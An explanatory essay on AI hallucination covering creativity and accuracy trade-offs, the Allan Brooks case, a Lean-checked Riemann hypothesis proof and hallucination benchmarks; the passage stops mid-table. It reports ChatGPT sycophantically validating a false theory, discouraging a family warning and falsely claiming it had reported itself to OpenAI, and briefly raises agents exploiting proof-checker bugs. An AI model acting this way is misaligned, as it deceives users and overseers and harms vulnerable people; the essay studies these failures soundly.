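The study by Sui and colleagues involved no readers, and they say that experiments with people are needed to establish any benefit. They cite research in which stories persuade people better than structured arguments do. They count this as an advantage of narrative, but it is a danger for readers who don't know that the story is false. The computer scientist Ted Selker warns in *Fantasy, the Restrained AI Cousin of Hallucination* (Communications of the ACM) that users enchanted by a good story forget to question it.

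### Bown's reply

Oliver Bown, who studies computational creativity at the University of New South Wales, answered Altman later in 2023 with *“Hallucinating” AIs Sound Creative, but Let’s Not Celebrate Being Wrong*. He argues that people can be creative without getting their facts wrong, so creativity is a poor excuse for inaccuracy.

Bown describes creative work as a search for a solution that nobody knows in advance. The search needs a way to generate candidates and a way to evaluate them. Generation can be "blind", meaning that the searcher does not know where the answer lies, but it need not be random. His example is a radar beam, which sweeps the whole sky in order. People in a brainstorming session delay evaluation to avoid rejecting a promising idea too soon, but they still evaluate the ideas eventually.

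On this account, a language model is a powerful generator that can combine many constraints, as when GPT-4 wrote a mathematical proof in Shakespearean verse. It can also criticise a draft, but it does not share the user's goals, so the user has to decide whether the result is good. People can imagine freely without mistaking what they imagine for fact, and Bown accepts that briefly suspending disbelief may help.

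Two of Bown's examples show what can happen when nobody evaluates the output. In the first, he asked GPT-4 to complete the title of a 2004 paper by Keith Downing, and it supplied a subtitle that belongs to a different paper on evolution. The answer was relevant and plausible, but useless as a citation. In the second, a supermarket released an app that invented recipes from the items in a customer's basket. The app recommended one of them, an "aromatic water mix", as a refreshing drink, but it would have produced chlorine gas. The recipe was novel, but that didn't help a customer who relied on the app for safe recipes.

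Bown's account explains why Holovaty benefited and his users did not, since Holovaty could evaluate the claim. But the fact that people can be both creative and accurate does not prove that language models can. If both abilities depend on the same parts of a model, reducing its false statements may also reduce its new ideas.

### Whether accuracy costs novelty

Developers can control how adventurous a model's text is with a setting called temperature. A model gives each possible next word a score z, and converts the scores into probabilities with this formula, where T is the temperature:

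probability of a word = exp(z ÷ T) ÷ sum of exp(z ÷ T) over all possible words

Language models produce more unusual text at higher temperatures. If one word has a probability of 80% at a temperature of 1 and the only alternative has 20%, lowering the temperature to 0.5 changes these to about 94% and 6%, and raising it to 2 changes them to about 67% and 33%. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) concludes that creativity and factual accuracy are fundamentally at odds, because low temperatures give accurate but repetitive text and high temperatures give varied but inaccurate text.

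That is true only when the likeliest word is also the right one. If the 80% word is wrong, lowering the temperature makes the error more frequent. Communications of the ACM's *The Promethean Dilemma of AI at the Intersection of Hallucination and Creativity* likewise says that a model can hallucinate without any randomness. If a model always gives the same wrong birthday, its answer is neither accurate nor novel.

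Methods designed to reduce hallucinations have mixed effects on novelty. Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues (2025), in *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?*, expected such methods to suppress it, and tested three of them on programming problems and story writing:

- Chain of Verification, in which the model drafts an answer, writes questions to check it, answers them and revises the draft, usually increased novelty. The gain reached about 12.5% for the smallest model on the programming problems.
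- DoLa, which compares the predictions of earlier and later layers of the model and favours words that gain support in the later ones, usually reduced novelty slightly, and by about 8% in the worst case.
- Retrieval, which gives the model relevant documents to draw on, made little difference. They tried it only on the programming problems.

These are crude measures of novelty. For stories, Banerjee and colleagues measured how varied the word sequences were. For programs, they counted techniques that did not appear in about 30 human solutions to the same problem, so a program could score well even if it didn't work.

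The best evidence for a real trade-off between creativity and accuracy comes from disabling parts of a model. In *Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs*, Glazer, Orgad and colleagues (2026) studied two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They disabled one internal component at a time by replacing its output with its average value, and picked the ten in each model whose removal most reduced creativity scores for stories. They then disabled the same components while the model answered factual questions. For several of them, this raised accuracy by more than disabling random components did.

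A second experiment compared the model's internal activity while it wrote creative stories and plain ones, and used the difference as a "direction" that could be added or subtracted. Adding it made the stories more surprising and the trivia answers less accurate, and subtracting it did the opposite. This direction also resembled the one that separates wrong answers from right ones, with a similarity of 0.74 in Qwen and 0.69 in Llama, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated.

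These experiments are stronger evidence than a correlation, because Glazer and colleagues changed the models and observed the effect. But it is not surprising that a model does worse at trivia when pushed towards story writing. The result does not mean that a model that can write inventive stories on request must also invent facts when asked for a date. Glazer and colleagues suggest designs that keep story writing separate from factual answering, and they don't know whether larger models behave the same way.

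They also measured creativity in one set of outputs and accuracy in another. *Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?* (2026) proposes scoring both in the same text, which is closer to what a user needs to know about an answer that looks like a good idea.

### "Intelligent" and "defective" hallucinations

In *Heaven-Sent or Hell-Bent?*, Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) try to separate useful inventions from useless ones. Their benchmark, HIC-Bench, has 100 open-ended tasks from ten scientific fields. One task is to design a transport system that uses quantum levitation to reduce traffic. Six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, each answered every task ten times, with a limit of 70 tokens (roughly 50 words) per answer.

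Two language models then acted as judges. They rated each answer from 1 to 5 for originality, feasibility and value, and also marked whether it contained a hallucination. An answer counts as an "intelligent hallucination" if it scores at least 4 for originality, at least 4 for value and at least 3 for feasibility. It is a "defective hallucination" if it contains factual errors, contradicts itself or seriously violates scientific principles, and has no innovative or practical worth. The remaining answers are neutral. The overall score combines the shares of each kind:

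score = w₁ × intelligent share + w₂ × neutral share

The two weights add up to 1, and defective answers score zero. Yang and colleagues normally use 0.6 and 0.4, and recommend raising the first weight for creative work and the second where accuracy matters, as in medicine.

Consider two answers to the levitation task, one intelligent and one neutral. With the usual weights, the intelligent answer earns 0.6 and the neutral one 0.4. If w₁ falls to 0.1, they earn 0.1 and 0.9, so the ranking reverses although neither answer has changed. The same happens to whole models:

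| | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligent | 52.6% | 9.6% |
| Neutral | 46.2% | 89.1% |
| Defective | 1.2% | 1.3% |
| Score with w₁ = 0.6 | 50.04 | 41.40 |
| Score with w₁ = 0.1 | 46.84 | 81.15 |

For DeepSeek-R1, the first score is 0.6 × 52.6 + 0.4 × 46.2 = 50.04, and the second is 0.1 × 52.6 + 0.9 × 46.2 = 46.84. It did poorly under the second set of weights because the formula then penalised original answers, including any that were correct. Yang and colleagues attribute the result to trouble maintaining precision, but in their own figures DeepSeek-R1 gave slightly fewer defective answers than GPT-4o.

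The name "intelligent hallucination" is misleading for a related reason. The definition requires originality, value and feasibility, but not falsehood, so it would include a sound new proposal that nobody would normally call a hallucination. One of the published examples of defective answers isn't false either. It responds to the levitation task by recommending collaboration with local governments, which strays from the request.

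The benchmark is therefore better at separating promising proposals from poor ones than at identifying useful falsehoods. Used that way, it gives some support to Bown. When Yang and colleagues dropped the instructions about feasibility and logical rigour, the models became more original without making more errors, at least by the judges' ratings. All six models produced more intelligent answers and fewer defective ones. For GPT-4o, the intelligent share rose from 9.6% to 18.6% and the defective share fell from 1.3% to 0.5%.

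### Telling them apart without checking

Readers can spot some defective answers without any engineering knowledge, such as an answer about local governments when the task was to describe a vehicle. Judging whether a relevant proposal is new and feasible is much harder, because the reader has to know what already exists and what is physically possible.

One answer that Yang and colleagues classed as an intelligent hallucination describes stretchable energy-storage devices woven into clothing. It is written as if the devices were already on sale, with claims that they "provide" high-density storage and charge rapidly. The human reviewer judged the materials feasible but considered that performance in a stretchable fabric not yet realistic. The wording does not separate the established part from the speculative part, so a reader without the relevant expertise could easily believe all of it.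 Yang and colleagues warn users against taking such answers as fact.

The automatic judges made mistakes too. When experts reviewed 600 answers about artificial intelligence, they agreed with 85.4% of the judges' "intelligent" labels. The judges also missed 12% of the answers that the experts considered defective. The ratings can help someone decide which ideas to look at first, but the ideas still need to be verified.

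How much this matters depends on what the reader wants to do and how easily they can check the output. *The Promethean Dilemma* contrasts requests for a poem, which has no single correct version, with requests for a list of capitals, which anyone can look up. Computer code leaves room for invention, and a programmer can check an unusual solution by running it against test cases. Scientists can likewise test a surprising claim in the laboratory. A shopper who got the chlorine recipe would have needed to know some chemistry to recognize the danger before mixing the ingredients.

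## Surprising scientific claims, checked and unchecked

In May 2025, ChatGPT persuaded Allan Brooks, a recruiter from Cobourg, Ontario, that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics. In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem. Neither man could confirm his result just by reading the model's output, because Brooks had no training in advanced mathematics and Alpöge's proof was 17 million lines long. Brooks's theory turned out to be empty and Alpöge's proof is correct, but the two men found this out in very different ways.

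### How Brooks's belief grew

*Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) dates the start to 6 May 2025, when Brooks watched a video about pi with his eight-year-old son and later asked ChatGPT about the number. Brooks remarked that mathematics seemed like "a 2D approach to a 4D world", and ChatGPT called this incredibly insightful. He then suggested that numbers might change over time. Thirty-six messages into the conversation, ChatGPT wrote that he had "pierced the veil". It encouraged him to write up the theory, which they named "chronoarithmics".

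Brooks had used ChatGPT for years to write emails and find recipes, and once to ask whether shepherd's pie could kill his dog. The trust he developed lacked what Lee and See call specificity, since a chatbot that is good at writing emails may be bad at recognising a mathematical discovery. ChatGPT had also changed without his knowing. In April, OpenAI had enabled it to remember details from earlier chats. Another update that month made ChatGPT flatter users so much that OpenAI withdrew the update, about a week before Brooks asked about pi.

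ChatGPT soon applied the theory to the knapsack problem, which asks how to fit the most valuable set of items into a bag of limited capacity, and then to cryptography. It told Brooks that they had broken the encryption that banks and governments rely on. On 15 May, at ChatGPT's urging, he warned security agencies in Canada and the US and wrote to cryptography experts. Two days later, it told him that a national security agency was probably watching him.

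Brooks also believed that he and ChatGPT had tested the theory. ChatGPT guided him through running programs that took hours on his laptop, though he couldn't tell what they computed. Running a program can be a good check only if someone knows which result would count against the theory. The one expert who replied offered a better test by sending Brooks puzzles to crack with his method. Anyone who has really broken a code can read a message that somebody else encrypted, even if they explain the theory badly. But the expert then stopped responding.

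### More than 50 requests for an honest opinion

Brooks had doubts from the beginning and raised them with ChatGPT. According to Futurism, he asked for its honest opinion of his ideas more than 50 times. When he asked whether he sounded crazy or delusional, it replied "Not even remotely crazy". On 13 May, he asked whether it was stuck in a role-playing loop, and it answered that he was "deep in the woods of something real".

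Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, later studied the whole conversation, which was more than a million words long and took about 300 hours. He applied OpenAI's tools for detecting this kind of behaviour to a stretch of more than 200 messages. Milton reports that ChatGPT agreed unwaveringly with Brooks in 86% of them and flattered him as unique in 91%.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows why such agreement is worth so little:

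odds after a check = odds before × (chance of passing if true ÷ chance of passing if false)

Suppose one amateur theory in 1,000 is sound, so the odds are 1 to 999. If a chatbot approves of every theory, the ratio in brackets is 1, and its approval doesn't change the odds, however often the user asks. If a different check passes every sound theory but only one unsound theory in 100,000, passing it raises the odds to about 100 to 1. Adler's 86% is a rough guide to how often ChatGPT agreed with an unsound theory. Even if ChatGPT agreed with every sound theory, its agreement would multiply the odds by only 1 ÷ 0.86, or about 1.16. Asking again adds little, because each new answer builds on the same conversation.

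Brooks did look for opinions outside the conversation. He sent screenshots to four old friends, but they were enthusiastic too. His brother told him to snap out of it. When Brooks mentioned this to ChatGPT, it wrote a long message arguing that his brother was mistaken, which gave Brooks a reason to discount a sound warning.

### A second chatbot

Brooks also took the theory to Gemini, Google's chatbot, which replied that if chronoarithmics worked, his mind would be "almost unprecedented in human history". Gemini did not confirm that it worked, but ChatGPT agreed with the assessment, and Brooks felt better for a while.

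On 24 May, Brooks realised that his first questions had been leading. He opened a new chat with Gemini, described the discovery as a hypothetical case and asked for the odds that it was incorrect. Gemini put the chance of a real discovery at "approaching 0%" and suggested that the other AI was mirroring its user's excitement. Brooks passed messages between the two chatbots for about half an hour, until ChatGPT conceded that the discovery was fake.

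The second question was much better than the first, and the answer helped free Brooks from a belief that was hurting him. But Gemini had only judged plausibility, relying on how unlikely such a discovery was and how chatbots tend to behave. It had not found an error in a proof or tried the method on a coded message, and it had been far more encouraging when Brooks worded the question differently. Gemini is also not a dependable source of caution. In a later test of how chatbots respond to signs of delusion, which 404 Media describes, Gemini and Grok did worst, while Claude and the newest GPT model were safest.

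Plausibility would also have been a poor guide to Alpöge's result. According to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026), expert forecasters had given only a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium Problem by the end of 2026. The Riemann hypothesis is one of these famous problems, and the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of it might come in 2050.

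ChatGPT's confession was as unreliable as its earlier praise. When Brooks demanded that it report itself to OpenAI, it told him that it had submitted "multiple critical flags" and that people would review the conversation. Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, reports that none of this was true. Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, didn't think ChatGPT could report itself, but its confident tone was so convincing that he wondered whether the company had added the ability. He knew to ask OpenAI, which confirmed that it had not.

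Brooks, who had no history of mental illness, told Michigan Public (2026) that the episode was "the most traumatic thing in my life". Another user, James, was trying to rescue a chatbot he believed needed his help when he read about Brooks in the New York Times and recognised his own situation. Brooks now works full time for the Human Line Project, which supports people harmed by chatbots. He sued OpenAI in November 2025, alleging that it designed ChatGPT to be "addictive, deceptive and sycophantic". OpenAI called his experience "an incredibly heartbreaking situation" and says it has since improved how ChatGPT responds to people in distress.

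*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analyses logs of such conversations from 19 people, who either answered a call for volunteers or came through the Human Line Project. The researchers left out eight non-English logs, as well as logs that were hard to process or showed no evidence of delusions. Because the logs were selected this way, they can help show how these conversations develop, but not how often they occur or how many users notice the problem early. The study also has no control group, unlike an experiment on how wrong advice affects confidence. *DelusionEval* (2026) argues that safety tests need long, realistic conversations of this kind, because general collections of chats don't capture them.

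### How a computer checks a proof

In 1859, Bernhard Riemann proposed that, apart from some well-understood cases, every point where the zeta function equals zero lies on a single line. This function encodes the prime numbers. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, it gives the tightest possible limit on how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value.

Readers had good reason to be sceptical of Alpöge's announcement. Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that mathematicians see claimed proofs of the hypothesis every year, and that almost all are wrong. Alpöge wrote only that he believed he had found a proof with Claude, and he said he had not yet mastered much of the mathematics it used. He released the proof in Lean instead of publishing a conventional paper. Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, statements and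 proofs precisely enough for a computer to check.

A much smaller proof, that the sum of two even numbers is even, shows how this works. An even number is twice some whole number, so the two numbers can be written as 2a and 2b. Their sum, 2a + 2b, equals 2(a + b), which is also twice a whole number. In Lean, the author has to justify each step with a definition, an assumption or an earlier result. For example, the step from 2a + 2b to 2(a + b) uses the distributive law from Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library. A small program called the kernel then checks every step.

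If a language model tried to prove that the sum of two odd numbers is odd, it would fail, because the numbers are 2a + 1 and 2b + 1, and their sum, 2(a + b + 1), is even. The model could write "clearly" or praise the user's insight, but the proof checker's kernel would still reject the proof. Because the kernel rejects false steps, a model can confabulate any number of them while it searches for a proof. Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, calls this check a far more stringent test than asking another language model whether an argument looks convincing.

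### Proving the right statement

A correct proof is of little use if the statement it proves is not the one intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A careless author might state it in Lean for all "natural numbers", which there include zero. The statement is then false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would accept it as a properly written statement but would reject any attempted proof.

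A statement that is true but weaker than the advertised one is more likely to mislead, because Lean will accept its proof. In October 2026, OpenAI released more than 700 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Xena reports that for around 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never said that the code covered everything, but a reader who sees "checked in Lean" next to a paper could easily assume that it did, and so trust a main theorem that Lean has not checked.

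For the Riemann hypothesis this problem had an unusually good solution. Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted, so nobody had to rely on Claude's wording. The day after Alpöge's announcement, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof on four grounds:

- Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis is correct.
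- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem is exactly Mathlib's statement.
- Lean's kernel and several other checkers accepted the proof.

The last point matters because a kernel is a program and can have bugs. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports that AI models became very good at finding such bugs during 2026. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit one instead of producing a real proof. Breitner has not seen an agent do this unprompted, but he wrote a new checker, con-leche, with a mathematical proof that it can never accept a false result. That guarantee assumes set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics. The communities also ran the checkers on an inert export of the proof, so that malicious code in the original files could not interfere.

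The number theorist Michael Rubinstein ran separate checks at the University of Waterloo and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 files compiled and that the results rest only on Lean's three standard axioms, or starting assumptions. A second, independently written kernel checked the 1,484,729 definitions and results on which the main theorems depend and found no errors. On 25 November, a team at Anthropic posted a shorter version of about 76,000 lines, which six kernels also accepted.

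Rubinstein used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to run his checks on the original proof. The result came from the kernels, so he did not have to rely on Claude to vouch for its own work, as Brooks had asked ChatGPT to do. Rubinstein published his scripts so that anyone could repeat the checks, and others ran their own checks on other machines and reached the same result. According to Williams, the proof could be wrong only if all of the checkers had unnoticed bugs at the same time.

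Mathematicians don't yet know why the proof works. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems, but it relies on 13 hypotheses that it doesn't prove outright. For now, mathematicians have better grounds for believing the proof's 17 million lines, which nobody has read, than any readable explanation of them.

Claude has sometimes encouraged people to check its work. According to Anthropic, after an earlier result about the zeta function in 2026, Claude recommended that a human number theorist check it. Two of the company's mathematicians examined the result, and Claude and another employee wrote a version in Lean. Such a recommendation is more helpful than the reassurance Brooks received, but the evidence that the result is correct came from the checks, not from the recommendation.

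### Proteins that researchers "hallucinate"

Most scientific claims are about the physical world, so a proof checker can't settle them. Protein design is a useful example because researchers there use "hallucination" to mean a design technique, not a false claim. The best-known paper is *De novo protein design by deep network hallucination*, by Anishchenko, Pellock and colleagues (2021).

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Anishchenko and colleagues used trRosetta, a neural network that predicts how far apart each pair of amino acids will be once the chain has folded. They began with random sequences, for which the network's predictions were vague, and then searched for sequences that produced sharp predictions:

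1. Change an amino acid at random.
2. Ask the network to predict the distances again.
3. Keep the change if the predictions have become sharper, and occasionally even if they haven't, so that the search doesn't get stuck.
4. Repeat many times.

They measured sharpness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Ramaswamy and colleagues also used for their chains of pictures. Here it measures how much the network's predicted probabilities for the distance between two amino acids differ from the average probabilities across proteins. Suppose only two distances are possible, near and far, and they are equally common on average. A prediction of 50% near and 50% far scores zero, while 90% near and 10% far scores about 0.37 (using natural logarithms).

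This search rewards the network's confidence and continues until it finds some, so that confidence is weak evidence that the finished design will work. A sequence might receive a high confidence score because of a flaw in the network and still not fold properly. Brooks's conversation had a similar weakness, because each message made the theory sound more impressive without testing it.

A real protein can fail to fold even when the network predicts its structure with high confidence. Anishchenko and colleagues made synthetic genes for 129 of their designs and put them into *E. coli* bacteria to produce the proteins. They purified the proteins and looked for ones that stayed in particles of a single size instead of clumping. They also measured how the proteins absorbed circularly polarised light, which gives a rough picture of the coils and sheets inside. Of the 129 designs, 27 (about 21%)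 passed both tests.

These tests can show that a protein has roughly the right kind of structure, but they can't locate its atoms. The team determined the full structure of three designs, two by X-ray crystallography and one by nuclear magnetic resonance, and all three closely matched the predictions. That is strong evidence that the method can produce new proteins with the intended shape, but showing that they do anything useful would take a different experiment. The network had predicted a definite shape for all 129 designs, including the 102 that failed in the laboratory.

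## How often models state falsehoods

No single figure describes how often language models state falsehoods. On one leading test of factual recall, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, the top-scoring model in late 2026, answers about 12% of the questions wrongly but has a "hallucination rate" of about 57%. The figures differ because they divide the same number of wrong answers by different totals.

### What a hallucination rate counts

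The test comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, designed it to penalise wrong guesses but not refusals. The questions cover business, health, law, software engineering and other fields. Each response counts as right, wrong, partly right or not attempted, and the hallucination rate leaves out the right ones:

hallucination rate = wrong ÷ (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

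The test also has a net score, which is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the version launched in October 2026, Fable 5.2 gets 79% right and has a net score of 67. It must therefore get about 12% wrong, which leaves 9% partly right or not attempted. That gives three different error rates:

- 12 of all 100 questions get a wrong answer (12%).
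- 12 of the 91 full answers are wrong (13%).
- 12 of the 21 questions that the model did not get right have a wrong answer (57%).

The published scores are whole numbers, so the last figure could be about six points too high or too low. The second figure is the relevant one for a reader who has an answer on the screen. The third describes what the model does when it fails to produce the right answer, not how often users see false answers.

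Even specialist publications confuse these rates. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that an earlier model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, had an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%. It defines the hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by total answers, but by that definition the right and wrong answers would add up to 142%. If the 88% applies only to the 46% of questions that the model did not get right, it gave wrong answers to about 40% of all questions, which also fits the article's net score of 13.

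Two models with the same accuracy can have very different hallucination rates. In this example, the first model's results are close to those of Gemini 3 Pro Preview, and the second model is invented:

| Out of 100 questions | Model that usually guesses | Model that often declines |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 54 | 54 |
| Wrong | 40 | 10 |
| Partly right or not attempted | 6 | 36 |
| Hallucination rate | 40/46 = 87% | 10/46 = 22% |
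| Share of full answers that are wrong | 40/94 = 43% | 10/64 = 16% |
| Net score | 14 | 44 |

The models show equal knowledge on this test, but the first gives users four times as many false answers.

A model that knows little can still have a low hallucination rate. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards, has the third-lowest rate on the current test, at 8%. Another tiny model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate, 1%, in an earlier 2026 ranking by Artificial Analysis. If such a model gets 10 questions right, gets 7 wrong and declines the other 83, its hallucination rate is 7 ÷ 90, or about 8%, but 7 of its 17 answers are false.

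Google's much more capable Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the two lowest rates on the current test, both 4%. Carbon therefore gets at most about 4 questions in 100 wrong, a third as many as Fable 5.2. But no model outside the Fable family has a net score above 64, so Carbon can be right on at most about two-thirds of the questions, compared with 79% for Fable. The choice between Carbon and Fable depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

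### Why scoring rewards guessing

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and zero for anything else, including "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues compare the models to students in an exam marked this way, who do best by guessing whenever they are unsure. A random guess at Adam Kalai's birthday has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so on average it scores slightly more than "I don't know".

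"Why Language Models Hallucinate" compares two hypothetical models. Model A always signals when it is unsure and never hallucinates. Model B is the same except that it guesses when it is unsure. Model B scores higher on tests that give no credit for expressing uncertainty, so a developer who tunes models to do well on those tests will tend to produce models like B, even if users would be better off with A.

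The remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers. Suppose a model should answer only when its confidence is above some threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t ÷ (1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is p, the average score from answering is:

average score = p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t)

This is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3 points:

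| Chance of being right | Average score from answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.80 − 0.20 × 3 = +0.20 | Answer |
| 75% | 0.75 − 0.25 × 3 = 0 | Either |
| 70% | 0.70 − 0.30 × 3 = −0.20 | Decline |

The net score in AA-Omniscience subtracts one point for each wrong answer, which corresponds to t = 0.5, so a guess that is 60% likely to be right still raises the expected score. A user who wants at least 75% confidence should subtract three points instead, and this can change which model ranks highest. Fable 5.2 has 79 right answers and 12 wrong ones, so its score would fall from 67 to 79 − 36 = 43. A more cautious hypothetical model with 65 right and 2 wrong would overtake it, falling only from 63 to 59.

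Penalties work only if a model's confidence is a fair guide to whether it is right. If a model is 95% sure of a false birthday, it will still give the date under a three-point penalty. We also can't tell from the argument how many of today's errors come from scoring. It does explain why a few specialised hallucination tests may not change much. Kalai and colleagues point out that the main benchmarks greatly outnumber such tests, and want those benchmarks to stop penalising "I don't know".

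### Right once and right every time

Someone who sees a model answer a question correctly may assume it will reliably answer similar questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption on 18 models, using 544 questions that are easy for most people. One question is how many coffee mugs in the foreground of a picture have no steam rising from them.

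The questions come in 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. A variant might rename the people in a puzzle or change the layout of a picture but requires the same skill. Each model answered every question six times, without web search or other tools.

The usual score is the share of single tries that are right. The stricter score is the chance that a model gets all four questions in a family right on four tries each, which takes 16 right answers. Suppose a model tries each question six times and makes only one mistake. For the question it missed once, only five of the 15 ways to pick four tries avoid the mistake. The family therefore scores 5 ÷ 15, or 33%, although 23 of the model's 24 tries (96%) were right.

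| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

Astra and Opus 5.5 are less than 7 points apart on single tries but more than 29 points apart on the strict measure, which requires every try to be right. Almost all the models got at least one of the 16 tries right in nearly every family (98.8% of families for Flash-Lite), so they seldom lacked the skill altogether. Scores also varied with reasoning effort, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 67.6% on the strict measure at its highest effort but 35.3% at low effort.

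If its errors were random, Opus 5.5 would get all 16 tries right only about 23% of the time (0.912^16). It does much better because its errors are concentrated on certain questions. On average across the models, about half of the shortfall from a perfect strict score came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, and the other half came from questions it got right on only some tries. Asking again can expose an inconsistent error, but not one that the model makes every time.

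Testing a model on a similar question is not a reliable check either. When one of the 12 best models made any mistakes in a family of four questions, it usually made them all on one question and answered the other three without error. A user who tested the model on one of those three would have seen no mistakes.

People's sense of difficulty is also a poor guide to how accurate a model will be. In a larger set of candidate questions, people did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in images, which people found easy, were among the tasks models did worst on. Across 19 kinds of question, human and model accuracy were negatively correlated (−0.64, where −1 would mean exactly opposite rankings). Someone who trusts a model on easy questions and doubts it on hard ones may therefore trust it more where it is less accurate, which is a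 failure of what Lee and See call specificity.

Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had already failed, so these error rates don't describe ordinary use. They also kept only question families in which at least three of four people had solved the original question, and even then individuals were right only 90.8% of the time. Each person answered each question once, so we don't know how consistent people would be over 16 tries.

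The exam also gives no credit for declining to answer. Opus 5.5 refused on 1.6% of its tries, and counting those refusals as correct would raise its strict score from 63.0% to 67.4%. AA-Omniscience would not have penalized them. Kelly and colleagues reason that a model should not refuse such harmless, basic questions, but by the argument about scoring, their exam rewards a model for guessing how many mugs there are when it can't tell.

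### The review study and its 60% rate

Another widely reported error rate, 60%, comes from the news part of *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025), a University of California, San Diego study that had separate parts on summaries and shopping. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* wrongly reported that AI hallucinated 60% of the time when asked about products.

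For that part, the researchers collected 2,801 descriptions of political news stories from after April 2025, when the models' training had already ended. They paired each description with a negated version, and asked the models whether each one was true. An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), gives results for three small models, from which several error rates can be worked out:

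| What counts as an error | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Phi-3-mini | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calling a true story false | 25% | 65% | 91% | 60% |
| Calling a negated story true | 58% | 28% | 2% | 29% |
| Getting at least one of a pair wrong | 79% | 85% | 92% | 85% |

The first row averages 60.33%, which matches the published hallucination rate, so that rate appears to be the share of true news stories that these models called false. Phi-3-mini called nearly everything false, so it did very badly on true stories and very well on negated ones. Random guessing would get at least one story wrong in 75% of pairs, and all three models did so more often.

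The 60% is also weak evidence about the effect of asking a model about recent events. The same models called an average of 55% of true stories false when the news was from 2016 to 2020, before their training ended. The models were small, and one model's training data ended in March 2023, so the figure is a poor guide to a chatbot in late 2026. Newer chatbots still make errors about the news. In August 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) found that several models repeated misinformation when asked about fake content and false claims circulating online, even after it had published its own checks.

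### What the shoppers did

To measure behaviour, the shopping part of the study had 70 people read either original reviews of products such as headsets, headlamps and radios or AI summaries of those reviews, according to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*. Those who read the summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for the original reviews. The difference is 32 percentage points, or a relative increase of about 60%, though news reports often describe it as "32% more likely". In their replies to reviewers, Alessa and colleagues add that people were willing to pay 4.5% more for a product after reading the summary.

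This is good evidence that a misleading summary can change a choice, but not that AI summaries generally do. The researchers deliberately picked summaries with one kind of faithfulness error, in which a neutral or negative review had become positive. The published study found that models changed the sentiment of the original in 26% of cases, but that figure includes news interviews and changes in every direction. In the earlier version of the study, only about 4% of product review summaries turned a neutral or negative review positive.

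The earlier figures for reviews don't support the claim in ScienceBlog's *Chatbots Are Rewriting What You Think About the Products You Buy* that the models tend to lean positive. Negative shifts were about as common as positive ones for three of the four models, and more than twice as common for Phi-3-mini. Some of the apparent shifts may also be labeling errors. The researchers used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to label the sentiment of each text, and its labels matched customers' star ratings in only 92% of a sample of reviews.

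The shoppers who read summaries could not have caught the error because they did not have the original reviews. Customers on a shopping website can usually scroll down to the reviews, but that takes some of the time the summary was meant to save.

### When an answer is worth checking

A simple rule, offered here as an illustration, is that checking an answer is worthwhile when:

chance of error × loss from an error > cost of checking

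The rule assumes that the check always catches the error and prevents the loss. Suppose a check takes £5 worth of a reader's time and acting on a false answer costs £100. Checking is then worthwhile if more than 5% of answers are wrong. The table compares two models over 1,000 answers:

| | 10% of answers wrong | 2% of answers wrong |
|---|---|---|
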